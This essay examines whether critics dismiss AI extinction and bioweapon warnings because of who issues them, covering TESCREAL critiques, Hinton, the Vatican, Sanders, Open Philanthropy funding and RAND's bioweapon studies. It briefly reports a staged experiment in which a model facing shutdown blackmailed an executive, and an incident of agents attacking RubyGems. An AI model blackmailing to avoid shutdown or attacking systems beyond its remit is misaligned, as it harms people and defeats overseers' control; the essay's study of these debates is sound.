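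Judging a claim false because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth, and he was right about the structure even though a dream is no evidence about molecules. *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of this fallacy, and jokes that by the same rule anybody with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. The joke answers the argument from ancestry but not the premise about prejudice. That premise concerns living people, and anyone can check whether longtermists cite Charles Murray with approval by reading what they have written.

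A debunking argument is stronger than the genetic fallacy because it concludes only that people would hold a belief whether or not it were true, not that the belief is false. Someone who looks at a stopped clock and concludes that it is ten past three would have concluded the same at any hour. Once they learn that the clock has stopped, they have no reason left for their belief, although it may be ten past three. To debunk the extinction warning, Gebru and Torres would have to show that TESCREAL ideology leads people to believe it regardless of what AI is like.

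Their own account makes that unlikely. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres as saying that the futures imagined by effective altruists and by accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, are "more or less identical". Torres told the audience that the two groups differ mainly in how probable they think it is that AGI will kill everybody. Torres also says that Yudkowsky was already committed to the idea of superintelligence when he began to worry about it in the early 2000s. If people with the same ideology disagree about the danger, the ideology can't be what makes some of them believe in it, though it may well explain why they all spend their lives thinking about AGI.

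Debunking does succeed against one version of the warning, which rests on the number of future people. Gebru remembered someone telling her, more than ten years earlier, that even a tiny chance of a murderous superintelligence made preventing it the most important task there was, because so many people would live in the future. Torres cited an estimate of 10<sup>58</sup> future people. If an action has a one in 10<sup>40</sup> chance of saving them, its expected value is 10<sup>18</sup> lives, over a hundred million times the present population of the world. Hardly anything one could learn about AI would push the probability low enough to change the answer, so someone who reasons this way would give the warning almost regardless of the evidence.

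Brennan replies that the people who worry about AI don't reason this way. They generally expect advanced AI well before 2100, and philosophers in the movement treat the arithmetic of tiny probabilities as a paradox they would like to get rid of. At larger probabilities, the case for worrying doesn't depend on counting future people. A 5 per cent chance that AI kills everyone alive comes to about 400 million expected deaths, which would be reason enough for anybody to worry. One can still doubt the 5 per cent figure, but the history of transhumanism doesn't help settle whether it is right.

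### Four conclusions the history might support

Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics researchers use the TESCREAL ideologies to challenge the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment, the study of how to make AI do what people want. These are separate charges, and the history of the ideologies supports some conclusions much better than others.

Tracing the ideology behind a warning doesn't show that the warning is false, and Torres, who co-wrote the TESCREAL genealogy, doesn't appear to believe that this one is. Brennan quotes an article in which Torres wrote that, if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". Torres therefore expects disaster from technology but rejects the longtermists' plans for avoiding it.

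Tracing a warning to an ideology shows that it is unsupported only if the person giving it has no reasons beyond the community's word or a calculation that relies on tiny probabilities. Against anyone else, a critic has to look at the arguments. Bareis and colleagues, who are sceptics themselves, complain that earlier work sorted the proponents by ideology and said little about whether their scenarios are plausible. They instead reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable share defined the dangerous machine by its consciousness, sentience or some other inner state that nobody can observe from outside. This is a good objection to those papers, but it may not apply to the best case for the warning, since Bareis and colleagues searched only two journal databases and noted that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate.

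**Its advocates should not set policy.** The history is a stronger argument here, because making policy includes deciding whose injuries count. The values of the people in charge therefore matter, even if they are excellent forecasters. Silva (2026) similarly argues in *Whose Safety?* that safety research leaves out anti-Black racism because of the field's intellectual roots. Silva had language models classify the abstracts of 69,290 conference papers. Of the 2,182 classified as safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it central.

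Those counts are weaker evidence of inherited prejudice than they look, because a division of labour between the fields would produce the same result. Each paper could go into only one class, and Silva defined AI ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would almost automatically count as ethics. Silva's evidence from the companies is better. Most of the frameworks in which AI developers say what would make them stop or add safeguards contain no trigger for racial harm, though NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes. People outside the companies had little part in choosing those triggers. One could object to that without mentioning eugenics, however, and the objection would be just as strong whatever the origins of the founders' ideas.

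**Its remedies serve its advocates.** This depends on the remedy. Gebru called the bundle a secular religion that suits billionaires, because it directs Musk's attention to saving humanity and away from the racial discrimination case at his factory. She also pointed out that OpenAI asked the US Congress for regulation, then talked of leaving the EU when the EU regulated. A safety programme that a company designs for itself can serve the company, but a ban on superintelligence would not. The heads of the leading US laboratories did not sign the 2025 statement that demanded such a ban.

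Brennan's own explanation of the quarrel has problems too. Brennan first writes that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts, since someone who thinks AI might kill everyone in 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry about climate change. Later in the same essay, Brennan writes that the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. Brennan ends by tracing Torres's critique to a rejection of technological progress, which is also an argument from a view's origins.

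Defenders of longtermism commonly charge that its critics must not care about future generations. Torres answered at the 2023 event that one can care about the climate and nuclear waste without being a longtermist, since longtermism adds a duty to colonise space and create as many people as possible. Some of the people under attack also see a difficulty with longtermism. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Conspiracy theories, left futurism and the attack on TESCREAL*, says that Torres and Gebru sometimes make false or misleading statements, but also that it is a problem if the movement's best moral theories seem to justify atrocities in imagined cases and publicly unacceptable risks in the real one.

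### What AlgorithmWatch keeps and what it drops

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, dislikes longtermism about as much as Gebru does but argues against it differently. In September 2025 it published a position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). The paper criticises effective altruism and longtermism by name, but it does not mention eugenics, and it says that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously. It sorts the risks roughly as follows.

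| Risk | Position | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exploited data workers, election misinformation, the burden of data centres | Keeps as a priority | Investigators can document these harms now |
| Emotional manipulation of users | Keeps | It is immediate, and existential risk research takes up funding that could go to it |
| Corporate power and the erosion of democracy | Keeps, also as a route to the collapse of civilisation | Societies need working institutions to face any later threat |
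| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Keeps; calls the companies' tests justified | None given |
| Extinction or subjugation by a misaligned AGI | Demotes; refuses to let it override the rest | It treats AGI as inevitable and rests on subjective probabilities |
| The loss of vast numbers of possible future lives | Drops as a trump over present claims | Human dignity is not a quantity that one can add up and trade against rights |

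Loi and colleagues call their first ground technological determinism. They think that people who talk about superintelligence take its arrival as given, so the public discusses how to align it but never whether to build it. As evidence they quote Sam Altman's confidence that OpenAI knows how to build AGI, and the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote with Fin Moorhouse that current trends would have to "grind to a halt" for business to go on as usual. This is a reasonable complaint about people who want to manage the arrival of AGI, but it doesn't apply to those who want to prohibit AGI, because they don't consider it inevitable.

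Their complaint about probability is better. Expected value calculations work well with frequencies, such as the results of many coin tosses, whereas a figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe comes from asking experts about something that has never happened. Loi and colleagues are right that multiplying such a figure by a near-infinite number of future people gives a false air of rigour. But an unreliable estimate may be too low as easily as too high. They also apply this standard unevenly. They suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, which could stop countries from cooperating and leave the world unable to deal with existential threats. They call this chain about as plausible a path to collapse as misaligned AI, and admit that their claim that longtermists neglect such chains needs more empirical research. There are no frequencies for this chain either, or for a pandemic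 started with a chatbot's help.

Their third ground is that ranking risks by expected lives lost favours utilitarians, though it looks neutral because almost everyone agrees that extinction is bad. Someone who thinks rights limit what anyone may do to a person, whatever the benefits elsewhere, cannot express that view as a number in the calculation. Loi and colleagues add that the two camps cannot have a real dialogue while longtermists keep this method, because it is designed to override every other concern. Brennan describes a less strict practice, in which large funders such as Open Philanthropy divide their money between present and future people.

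Loi and colleagues also discuss money. They say at the outset that these schools of thought receive outsized resources, and they cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research in their discussion of determinism. In a later section on influence, they mention that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich then became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. They also argue that extinction is a convenient risk for investors, who lose nothing if AI stays under control and won't be alive to bear the losses if it doesn't. These points help explain why longtermist ideas have done so well in politics, but the three objections don't depend on them.

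The best evidence that AlgorithmWatch judges claims and not just sources is in a footnote. Loi and colleagues looked through job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI and found that both companies "appropriately prioritize" tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but also seemed to put substantial resources into more speculative scenarios. The source explanation does not predict different verdicts on work by the same companies. However, the approval is only one clause, and it is given without a reason. Perhaps AlgorithmWatch accepts the weapons tests because they concern people using known kinds of weapons, which would be a judgement about content. Or perhaps an organisation that has spent years investigating what companies and governments do to people finds threats from humans more believable than threats from machines, in which case the selection explanation fits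 just as well.

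## The same warning from outside effective altruism: Hinton, the Vatican and Bernie Sanders

AlgorithmWatch reached different verdicts on different work by the same companies. Another test is to compare how critics respond to the same warning from different speakers. If they reject the extinction warning because effective altruists give it, they should be more receptive when it comes from someone outside the movement. Geoffrey Hinton, the Vatican and the American senator Bernie Sanders have all warned that people could lose control of AI, and none of them is an effective altruist. But in a broader version of this explanation, critics distrust wealth, the technology industry and high status in general, and by that standard Hinton is hardly an outsider.

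### Hinton and his former colleagues at Google

Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, resigned from Google in May 2023 so that he could warn that AI could soon surpass people in intelligence and learn to destroy humanity on its own. Google had fired Gebru in 2020 after she refused to withdraw a paper on AI's harms to marginalised people. Hinton said on CNN that her concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his.

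Meredith Whittaker replied the same week. She had organised Google employees against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for American military drones, and left in 2019. She says Google forced her out, but Google says she chose to go. By 2023 she was president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's media appearances an "autumn-years redemption tour". She said she had not seen him at the rallies or heard him object when Google hired a union-busting firm, and she thought people who kept quiet had tacitly endorsed the punishment of those who spoke up. Hinton had told CNN that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. Whittaker answered that workers have more power when they stay and collectively refuse to do the work.

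Effective altruism does not come up in the interview. Whittaker criticised the speaker's conduct, money and fame. She imagined him reasoning that present harms don't threaten him, because he has millions of dollars and stakes in many AI start-ups, but that a superintelligent machine would end the power of "men like me". She also pointed out that women, particularly Black women and other women of colour, had raised the earliest and most concrete concerns about AI, and that people found them easy to ignore until they heard them "from the father".

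The point about money is weaker than it sounds, because an investor in AI start-ups could lose a lot of money if governments believed the warning and halted the work. Her criticism that Hinton failed to stand up for his colleagues may be fair, but he could still be right about neural networks.

Whittaker also gave reasons for doubting the warning that don't depend on who gives it. She saw no evidence that large machine-learning models have "the spark of consciousness", and she pointed out that they run in data centres, which people can unplug and floods can stop. She said that people who talk to a fluent program fall into a kind of trance, like children telling ghost stories, and that this distracts them from the handful of corporations that decide what to build and whom it serves.

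Only some of this addresses Hinton's warning, which Fast Company summarises as being about intelligence. A program with no inner life could still do great damage. The argument about unplugging does address the warning, because if it is right, people could still stop the machine. One could reply that the program might first copy itself to other computers, but that disagreement is about how the danger would work, not about who Hinton is.

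Hinton's case is a poor test of the source explanation because the critics had other reasons to object to him. He had worked for the company that pushed out several of them, and he had just told a reporter that the harms Gebru studied mattered less than his own worry. Whittaker found it "stunning" that anyone could deny that harms to Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers are existential. She might have been just as angry if someone she had never met had said the same thing.

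### The Vatican's note on AI

The Catholic Church had no such history with the critics. In January 2025 two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, published *Antiqua et nova*, a long note on AI approved by Pope Francis. The note covers much of the ethics camp's agenda. It warns that AI can deskill workers, subject them to automated surveillance and force them to keep pace with machines, and that it could worsen discrimination and inequality. It also warns that a few powerful companies control AI's main applications and that AI consumes vast amounts of energy and water. Like *Stochastic Parrots* in 2021, it complains that practitioners' anthropomorphic language blurs the line between human and machine.

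The Vatican raises the worry about control in a passage on responsibility, where it says that as models learn more independently, people may become less able to make sure the models serve human purposes. It discusses existential risk in the section on war. There it calls it a small step from machines that kill autonomously with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction, and reports the fear of some AI researchers that such technology could wipe out whole regions or the human race. It wants people to take this danger seriously, but in the next paragraph it ranks the misuse of AI by malicious people as the "more immediate and pressing concern". Its warning is milder than Hinton's and starts from weapons that people choose to build.

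The note poses a problem for the TESCREAL argument. The Vatican takes the risk of extinction seriously, but in a footnote it rejects transhumanism, the ideology to which Gebru and Torres trace the warning, for treating the human body as an obstacle. People can evidently worry about extinction without accepting transhumanism, although the researchers the Vatican had in mind may have done both.

A critic who distrusts the technology industry could still find something to distrust in Rome. Religion News Service's *Why Anthropic is helping unveil the pope's new encyclical on AI* (2026) describes the Minerva Dialogues, conversations between church officials and technology leaders such as Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn. Altman and Hassabis had private audiences with Francis. Hart, in *The race to AGI-pill the pope*, reports that the researcher John-Clark Levin gathered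 roughly three dozen academics, scientists, policy researchers and priests to get the Vatican to take AI doomsday scenarios seriously. And when Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, which is about AI, in May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Christopher Olah was there, according to Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026), in *Pope Leo called AI an ‘instrument of domination, exclusion and death.’*

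Despite all this contact, the encyclical does not explicitly mention AGI or catastrophic risk, according to Levin's *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*. The 2025 note mentioned both, and Levin was surprised by the omission. ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* adds that the encyclical has passages that criticize companies like Anthropic, and that people see the Pope as someone who isn't trying to sell them anything.

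Bender, Gebru and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, do not appear to have published any reaction to the 2025 note. That doesn't mean they accept it, since they may never have read the 117-paragraph document, or may have read it and decided that one paragraph on existential risk was not worth disputing.

At least one scholar of AI ethics, Abeba Birhane, has publicly joined the warning. Birhane, who directs the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, met with Hinton, Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in September 2025 to discuss AI and the future of humanity, according to Trinity's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025). The group addressed an appeal, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, to Pope Leo. *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility*, by Benanti, Bengio and colleagues, lists her among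 the appeal's drafters. The appeal begins with harms that AI is already causing, such as wider inequality and environmental damage, and calls on scientists to listen to data workers. It also calls for almost the same conditional ban on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute demanded a month later.

Birhane helped draft the appeal, which is better evidence than a signature on a finished letter. Another drafter recalls in LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* that the group met online several times before writing the text together at the Vatican. Tegmark, the institute's president, was there, so distrust of the institute did not keep her away. She may still not share Hinton's fears, because a group text is a compromise and she may have accepted the sentence on superintelligence in return for the one on data workers.

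### Sanders and the critics who admired him

Sanders is a better test than Hinton because some of the critics had admired him for years. He is a socialist who has spent his career defending trade unions and attacking billionaires, and his early warnings about AI included loss of control alongside these older concerns. In a December 2025 article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders asked whether robot soldiers would make leaders more willing to go to war, and whether AI threatens human control of the planet. He cited Hinton, who had told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than people. The summary of a later Wall Street Journal article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, said that AI kills "jobs, equality, connection, democracy and maybe the human race".

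In spring 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to ban new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Sanders talked about extinction at length when he announced the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs.

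His demands then grew. In May, his Senate office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* called for progress towards a treaty to ban superintelligence. In August he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, telling them to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026). In September he announced a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

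Sanders is not close to the established safety organisations. Transformer quotes his adviser Faiz Shakir accusing them of "coziness around AI development". But Sanders relies on some of the same experts.

Bender and Hanna, who run a podcast and newsletter that mock exaggerated claims about AI, have followed Sanders closely. Their newsletter responded to his December article within days. In *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, Muldowney (2025) applauded his concern for working people and backed several proposals from a report by his Senate committee, including a 32-hour week, profit-sharing and a tax on robots. But Muldowney criticized the committee for using ChatGPT to predict that automation could replace nearly 100 million jobs in ten years, without speaking to any of the workers. Muldowney also wanted Sanders to stop taking cues from "AI Doomers like Hinton and others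 with vested industry interests". Muldowney therefore judged Sanders's proposals individually, but still cited vested interests as a reason to reject his advisers.

The longest response came in May 2026, after Sanders held a panel on the existential threat of AI with Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger and two Chinese experts. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, played clips from the panel to Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher. Maréchal said Sanders had been on the right side of history about many things, but none of the three was less critical of the warning because it came from him. Hanna said that having held good policy positions in the past does not make anyone immune.

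Many of their objections concern the panel's claims. Maréchal agreed that it would be bad if a superintelligence took control and wiped out humanity, but said the scenario is "made up". The panel had compared AI to nuclear weapons, and she answered that nuclear weapons exist and that nobody thinks the bombs make decisions. Hanna thought that Krueger, by talking about autonomous systems, shifted responsibility away from the officials and companies that connect software to critical systems. She also argued that a high score on a coding benchmark doesn't show what a system can do in real work, and Bender added that the answers may have been in the system's training data.

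Tegmark had described an experiment in which a model, told that it would be shut down, blackmailed the executive responsible. Bender explained the result as "interactive fiction" that Anthropic had written with its model. The scenario was indeed staged, so it can't show how often a system in ordinary use would do the same. But a program that chooses blackmail in a staged mailbox might also choose it in a real one. Hanna also dismissed Krueger's statement that the leading companies use AI to write almost all of their code. AI does now write most of the code at those companies, so Krueger was close to the truth. This doesn't affect her point about responsibility, but it counts against her general suspicion that such claims are sales talk.

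Maréchal also said that effective altruists were funding congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, and that this gave progressives in Washington a motive to ally with them against the technology industry's right wing. None of the three suggested that the money had bought Sanders. Maréchal had asked around Washington and found no one who knew why he had changed, and Bender guessed that he liked the idea of being the hero who saves humanity.

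Gebru was harsher when Sanders published a video about AI and privacy. She shared his post with the comment that "at this point, Bernie’s job seems to be lobbying for Anthropic", and later explained that she was objecting to a long-running "corporate psyop". This is the best evidence for the source explanation in any of the three cases, because she herself calls privacy "a real problem" but still responded by naming a company that might benefit. Her charge is hard to reconcile with Sanders's bill, which would stop Anthropic from developing more powerful models.

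### Narrow and broad distrust

We can separate the two versions of the source explanation by asking whether each objection would still apply if the speaker had no ties to EA, and then if the speaker also had no wealth or ties to industry.

| Objection | Applies without an EA tie? | Applies without wealth or industry ties either? |
|---|---|---|
| EA money wins allies in Washington (Maréchal) | No | No |
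| Hinton is rich and invests in AI (Whittaker) | Yes | No |
| Sanders seems to lobby for Anthropic (Gebru) | Yes | No |
| Hinton did not support his colleagues (Whittaker) | Yes | Only to someone with a similar record |
| People can still unplug the machines (Whittaker) | Yes | Yes |
| Superintelligence is made up (Maréchal) | Yes | Yes |
| The warning takes responsibility away from people (Hanna, Maréchal) | Yes | Yes |

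The narrow version of the theory, in which critics reject the warning because of EA ties, fits these cases poorly. Whittaker dismissed Hinton without mentioning the movement, and Bender and Hanna dismissed a senator whose own adviser criticises safety groups. A defender could reply that the movement's ideas reached Sanders through Tegmark and Hinton. The speakers are certainly not independent. Hinton advised Sanders, helped draft the appeal to the Pope, and was on the programme for Sanders's Senate hearing in September 2026, according to Common Dreams. Sanders told the panel that he is not "a big tech guy", so critics are right not to count him as another expert witness. But if distrust of one speaker extends to everyone who listened to them and repeats the warning, no change of speaker could test the theory.

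The broad version explains more. It fits much of what Whittaker said about Hinton, as well as Gebru's remark about Anthropic. It fits the podcast less well, because Sanders didn't make his career in Silicon Valley and the hosts would have liked to be on his side. The critics were equally sure that both men were wrong, but how they explained the error depended on who was speaking. Whittaker thought Hinton was worried about his own power, whereas Bender and her colleagues thought Sanders had been misled by a story.

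Continued rejection also fits the content explanation, because someone who believes superintelligence is imaginary has no reason to change their mind when a trusted senator warns of it. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reports that Bender made the same objection in January 2026, without directing it at any particular speaker, when she argued that current AI tools share little with the thinking, feeling machines of science fiction.

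The selection explanation also predicts continued rejection, so new speakers can't help distinguish it from the content explanation, but new evidence might. On the podcast in May, Maréchal asked whether there was any evidence that the blackmail Tegmark described had actually happened. When Bernie Sanders announced his bill, his Senate office quoted him as saying that nearly every day brings a story of companies losing control of their technology. The attack on RubyGems by OpenAI's agents, which became public the same month, is a documented incident of that kind that happened outside any staged test.

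## Bioweapon warnings and the money behind them

Maréchal could call the extinction warning made up because she doesn't believe in superintelligence. That reason doesn't apply to the same community's warning that a chatbot could help somebody make a biological weapon, because a human would supply the intention and the software would only have to provide and explain information. From late 2023, critics had two other reasons to reject this warning. Some pointed out that one billionaire's philanthropy was paying many of the people who advised Washington on such dangers. Others asked what a chatbot could tell a terrorist that a search engine couldn't.

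### Open Philanthropy in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the story for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Each of the three lieutenants on AI legislation to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just unveiled plans to license AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay people to work in government.

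The programme included biology early on. Open Philanthropy lists $2,869,940 for its 2022 class of technology policy fellows and files the grant under both biosecurity and AI. It was the first funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in Washington. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of Horizon's fellows had backgrounds in AI and biotechnology.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the placements a conflict of interest because fellows might write rules that their funders cared about. Horizon replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Both sides could be right, because a programme that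 advertises for people who know about AI and pandemics will attract people who already worry about them, even if it never tells them what to think.

Politico's second story, in December, was about RAND, a research institute that has advised the US government for decades. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that October. Among other things, it required companies with the most advanced systems to test whether people could use them to make biological or nuclear weapons, and to report the results. According to VentureBeat, Politico found that RAND researchers had strongly influenced the order's requirements and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

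The funder's own records confirm grants to RAND of $5.5 million in April 2023 (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*) and $10.5 million in October (Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*). By May 2024 Open Philanthropy also listed $14 million for RAND's work on biosecurity. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend all three grants at his discretion. Politico described Matheny as a well-known effective altruist, and he was a trustee of the body that appoints part of Anthropic's board.

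The story embarrassed VentureBeat's reporter, who had just published an article on AI security without noticing any of these links. The reporter's interviewees had included Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND centre on biological threats and emerging technology. Nevo had said that within two years AI could plausibly matter for national security, for instance because malicious people might use it to develop biological weapons. When the reporter asked about the money, Nevo gave the selection explanation, which also applies to him. He said that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security at all, so anyone with long experience had probably come across them. He also said that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order.

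Critics used the funding in two ways. Politico's article relayed a fear that the network's focus on long-term risks would divert Congress from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* put RAND's money from Open Philanthropy at $25 million and treated it as a reason to distrust the order, including its biological tests. The first complaint is about priorities and is reasonable, although Lazzaro notes that five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, so the fellows were not the only influence on Congress. To support the second complaint, critics would still have to show that the tests are a bad idea.

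### What does a chatbot add?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much danger open models add to what already exists, which they call marginal risk. Open models are those whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone can download. If a model repeats what is already on Wikipedia, its answer may look alarming without adding any danger.

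Kapoor and colleagues set out six things that a study of misuse should do: name the threat, describe both the risk and the defences that exist without open models, give evidence that the models add to the risk, consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state its assumptions. They scored seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. The study on biological weapons named its threat clearly and said a little about existing defences, but it missed the other four steps, more than any other study. It never compared what people can learn from a model with what they can learn from the internet. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study may still be right.

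The test does not seem to favour the harms that the ethics camp cares about. It did show considerable marginal risk from one of them, fake sexual images of real people. But a study of disinformation, another of that camp's usual concerns, failed the test for much the same reasons as the bioweapons study. The test also works the same way whoever paid for the study.

The critics had interests too. Some of the paper's co-authors worked for Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which release, host or promote open models and would lose something if governments restricted those models. Another co-author, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, is harder to classify by funder, because Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $863,143 for a project he leads to build a benchmark for AI research skills.

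Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, object to the bioweapon warning on other grounds. They call it hypothetical and argue that it has distracted people from what armies already do with AI. Their main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. They say these systems facilitated a significant civilian death toll. The systems are not chatbots, but companies have begun to offer armies general-purpose models for surveillance and choosing targets.

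Khlaaf and colleagues also think that the fear of bioweapons has produced the wrong rules. Biden's order required companies to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Almost no existing model reached the general limit, so the rule didn't cover military uses of today's models. Another favoured measure, keeping a model's weights secret, does nothing about the personal data inside the model, which can help an army find people. Khlaaf and colleagues would rather make developers remove personal data from training sets, and they suggest that armies may have to stop building on commercial models.

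In 2023 Whittaker attacked Hinton's wealth and motives, but the argument she makes with Khlaaf and West depends on a standard of evidence, not on who funds the research on bioweapons. They want every claim about an AI system to be narrow enough to disprove, which is how engineers assess safety-critical and military equipment. People trained in that tradition will be impatient with forecasts whoever makes them, so the selection explanation fits this paper well.

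However, "hypothetical" can mean that nobody has shown that AI helps with such weapons, or merely that no such attack has happened yet. The first would be a serious objection, but the second is true of every disaster that people prevent. And the evidence from Gaza, however grim, can't show whether chatbots help terrorists.

### RAND runs the comparison

By then, researchers at RAND had tested a narrow, falsifiable version of the claim and made the comparison that Kapoor and colleagues found missing. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 12 teams of three to plan an attack on paper. All the teams could use the internet, and eight, chosen at random, could also use one of two chatbots. They had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person. Eight experts, half in biology and half in security, then scored the plans from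 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

The plans made with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, and those made without one scored 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64 per cent of the time. Neither group wrote a plan that the experts considered satisfactory.

This is a fairly weak result, mostly because 12 teams is a very small sample. The margin of error implied by the published figures is about one point either way, so the chatbots could have improved the plans by 0.8 of a point or worsened them by 1.2 without the researchers being able to tell. Mouton and colleagues found that the make-up of a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. They tested only planning, used only models available in summer 2023, and did not measure how far those models were from being useful.

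The study's conclusion reached the public with less of this caution. Walsh (2024), discussing the study's limits in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes it in a much stronger form: "large language models do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack".

RAND's finding counts against the argument that Open Philanthropy was paying RAND to frighten Congress, because it would not have served that purpose. RAND also publicized the finding, leading a newsletter with it, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). Three months later, Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $2.5 million, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*.

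There are two complications. RAND attributed the study's funding only to "gifts from RAND supporters" and its own income, so Open Philanthropy may not have paid for this study. Mouton and colleagues also recommended further monitoring and larger experiments, which a cynic could attribute to researchers' interest in getting more work. But they could have made the same recommendations more effectively after an alarming result.

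Kapoor and colleagues cited the finding a month later in support of their own doubts. They evidently didn't think Open Philanthropy's gifts had compromised RAND's research, though people find it easier to trust a study they agree with.

Since then, the evidence supporting the warning has grown stronger. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make bioweapons. OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies called these steps precautions and did not claim to have proved the danger.

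RAND has since published the opposite of its earlier conclusion. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments have relied too heavily on the idea of tacit knowledge, practical skill that people cannot learn from a text. Kapoor and colleagues had come close to the tacit knowledge argument when they wrote that access to information might not be the main obstacle. Brent and McKelvey dispute that argument directly, but they rely on historical cases, which are a different kind of evidence from a randomised comparison. They also consider the usual benchmarks inadequate.

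Their paper appeared almost exactly two years after Nevo's forecast, but it is weaker confirmation than it seems because Nevo and RAND's new authors belong to the same institute. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026), the proceedings of a RAND workshop, describes misuse as a growing concern among researchers, policymakers and security professionals, but this concern is not a measurement of the risk. Still, the 2024 result no longer offers much reassurance, because it describes chatbots that are now more than three years old.

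### How much to discount an interested source

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI system would seriously help somebody make a biological weapon. An institute then publishes a warning. How far the reader should change their mind depends on how often such an institute warns when the danger is real and how often it warns when it isn't. The rates in the first two rows of this table are invented, and the other two rows are calculated from them.

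| | Independent source | Interested source |
|---|---|---|
| Warns when the danger is real | 80% | 90% |
| Warns when there is no danger | 10% | 60% |
| Reader's estimate after a warning | 47% | 14% |
| Reader's estimate after a finding of no danger | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous. The independent source warns about 80 of the dangerous systems and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so 80 of its 170 warnings, or 47 per cent, are correct. The interested source warns about 90 dangerous systems and 540 harmless ones, so only 90 of its 630 warnings, or 14 per cent, are correct. On these figures, the critics of Open Philanthropy have a strong point. A reader who knows only that an interested institute has issued a warning should raise their estimate of the danger just slightly, from 10 to 14 per cent.

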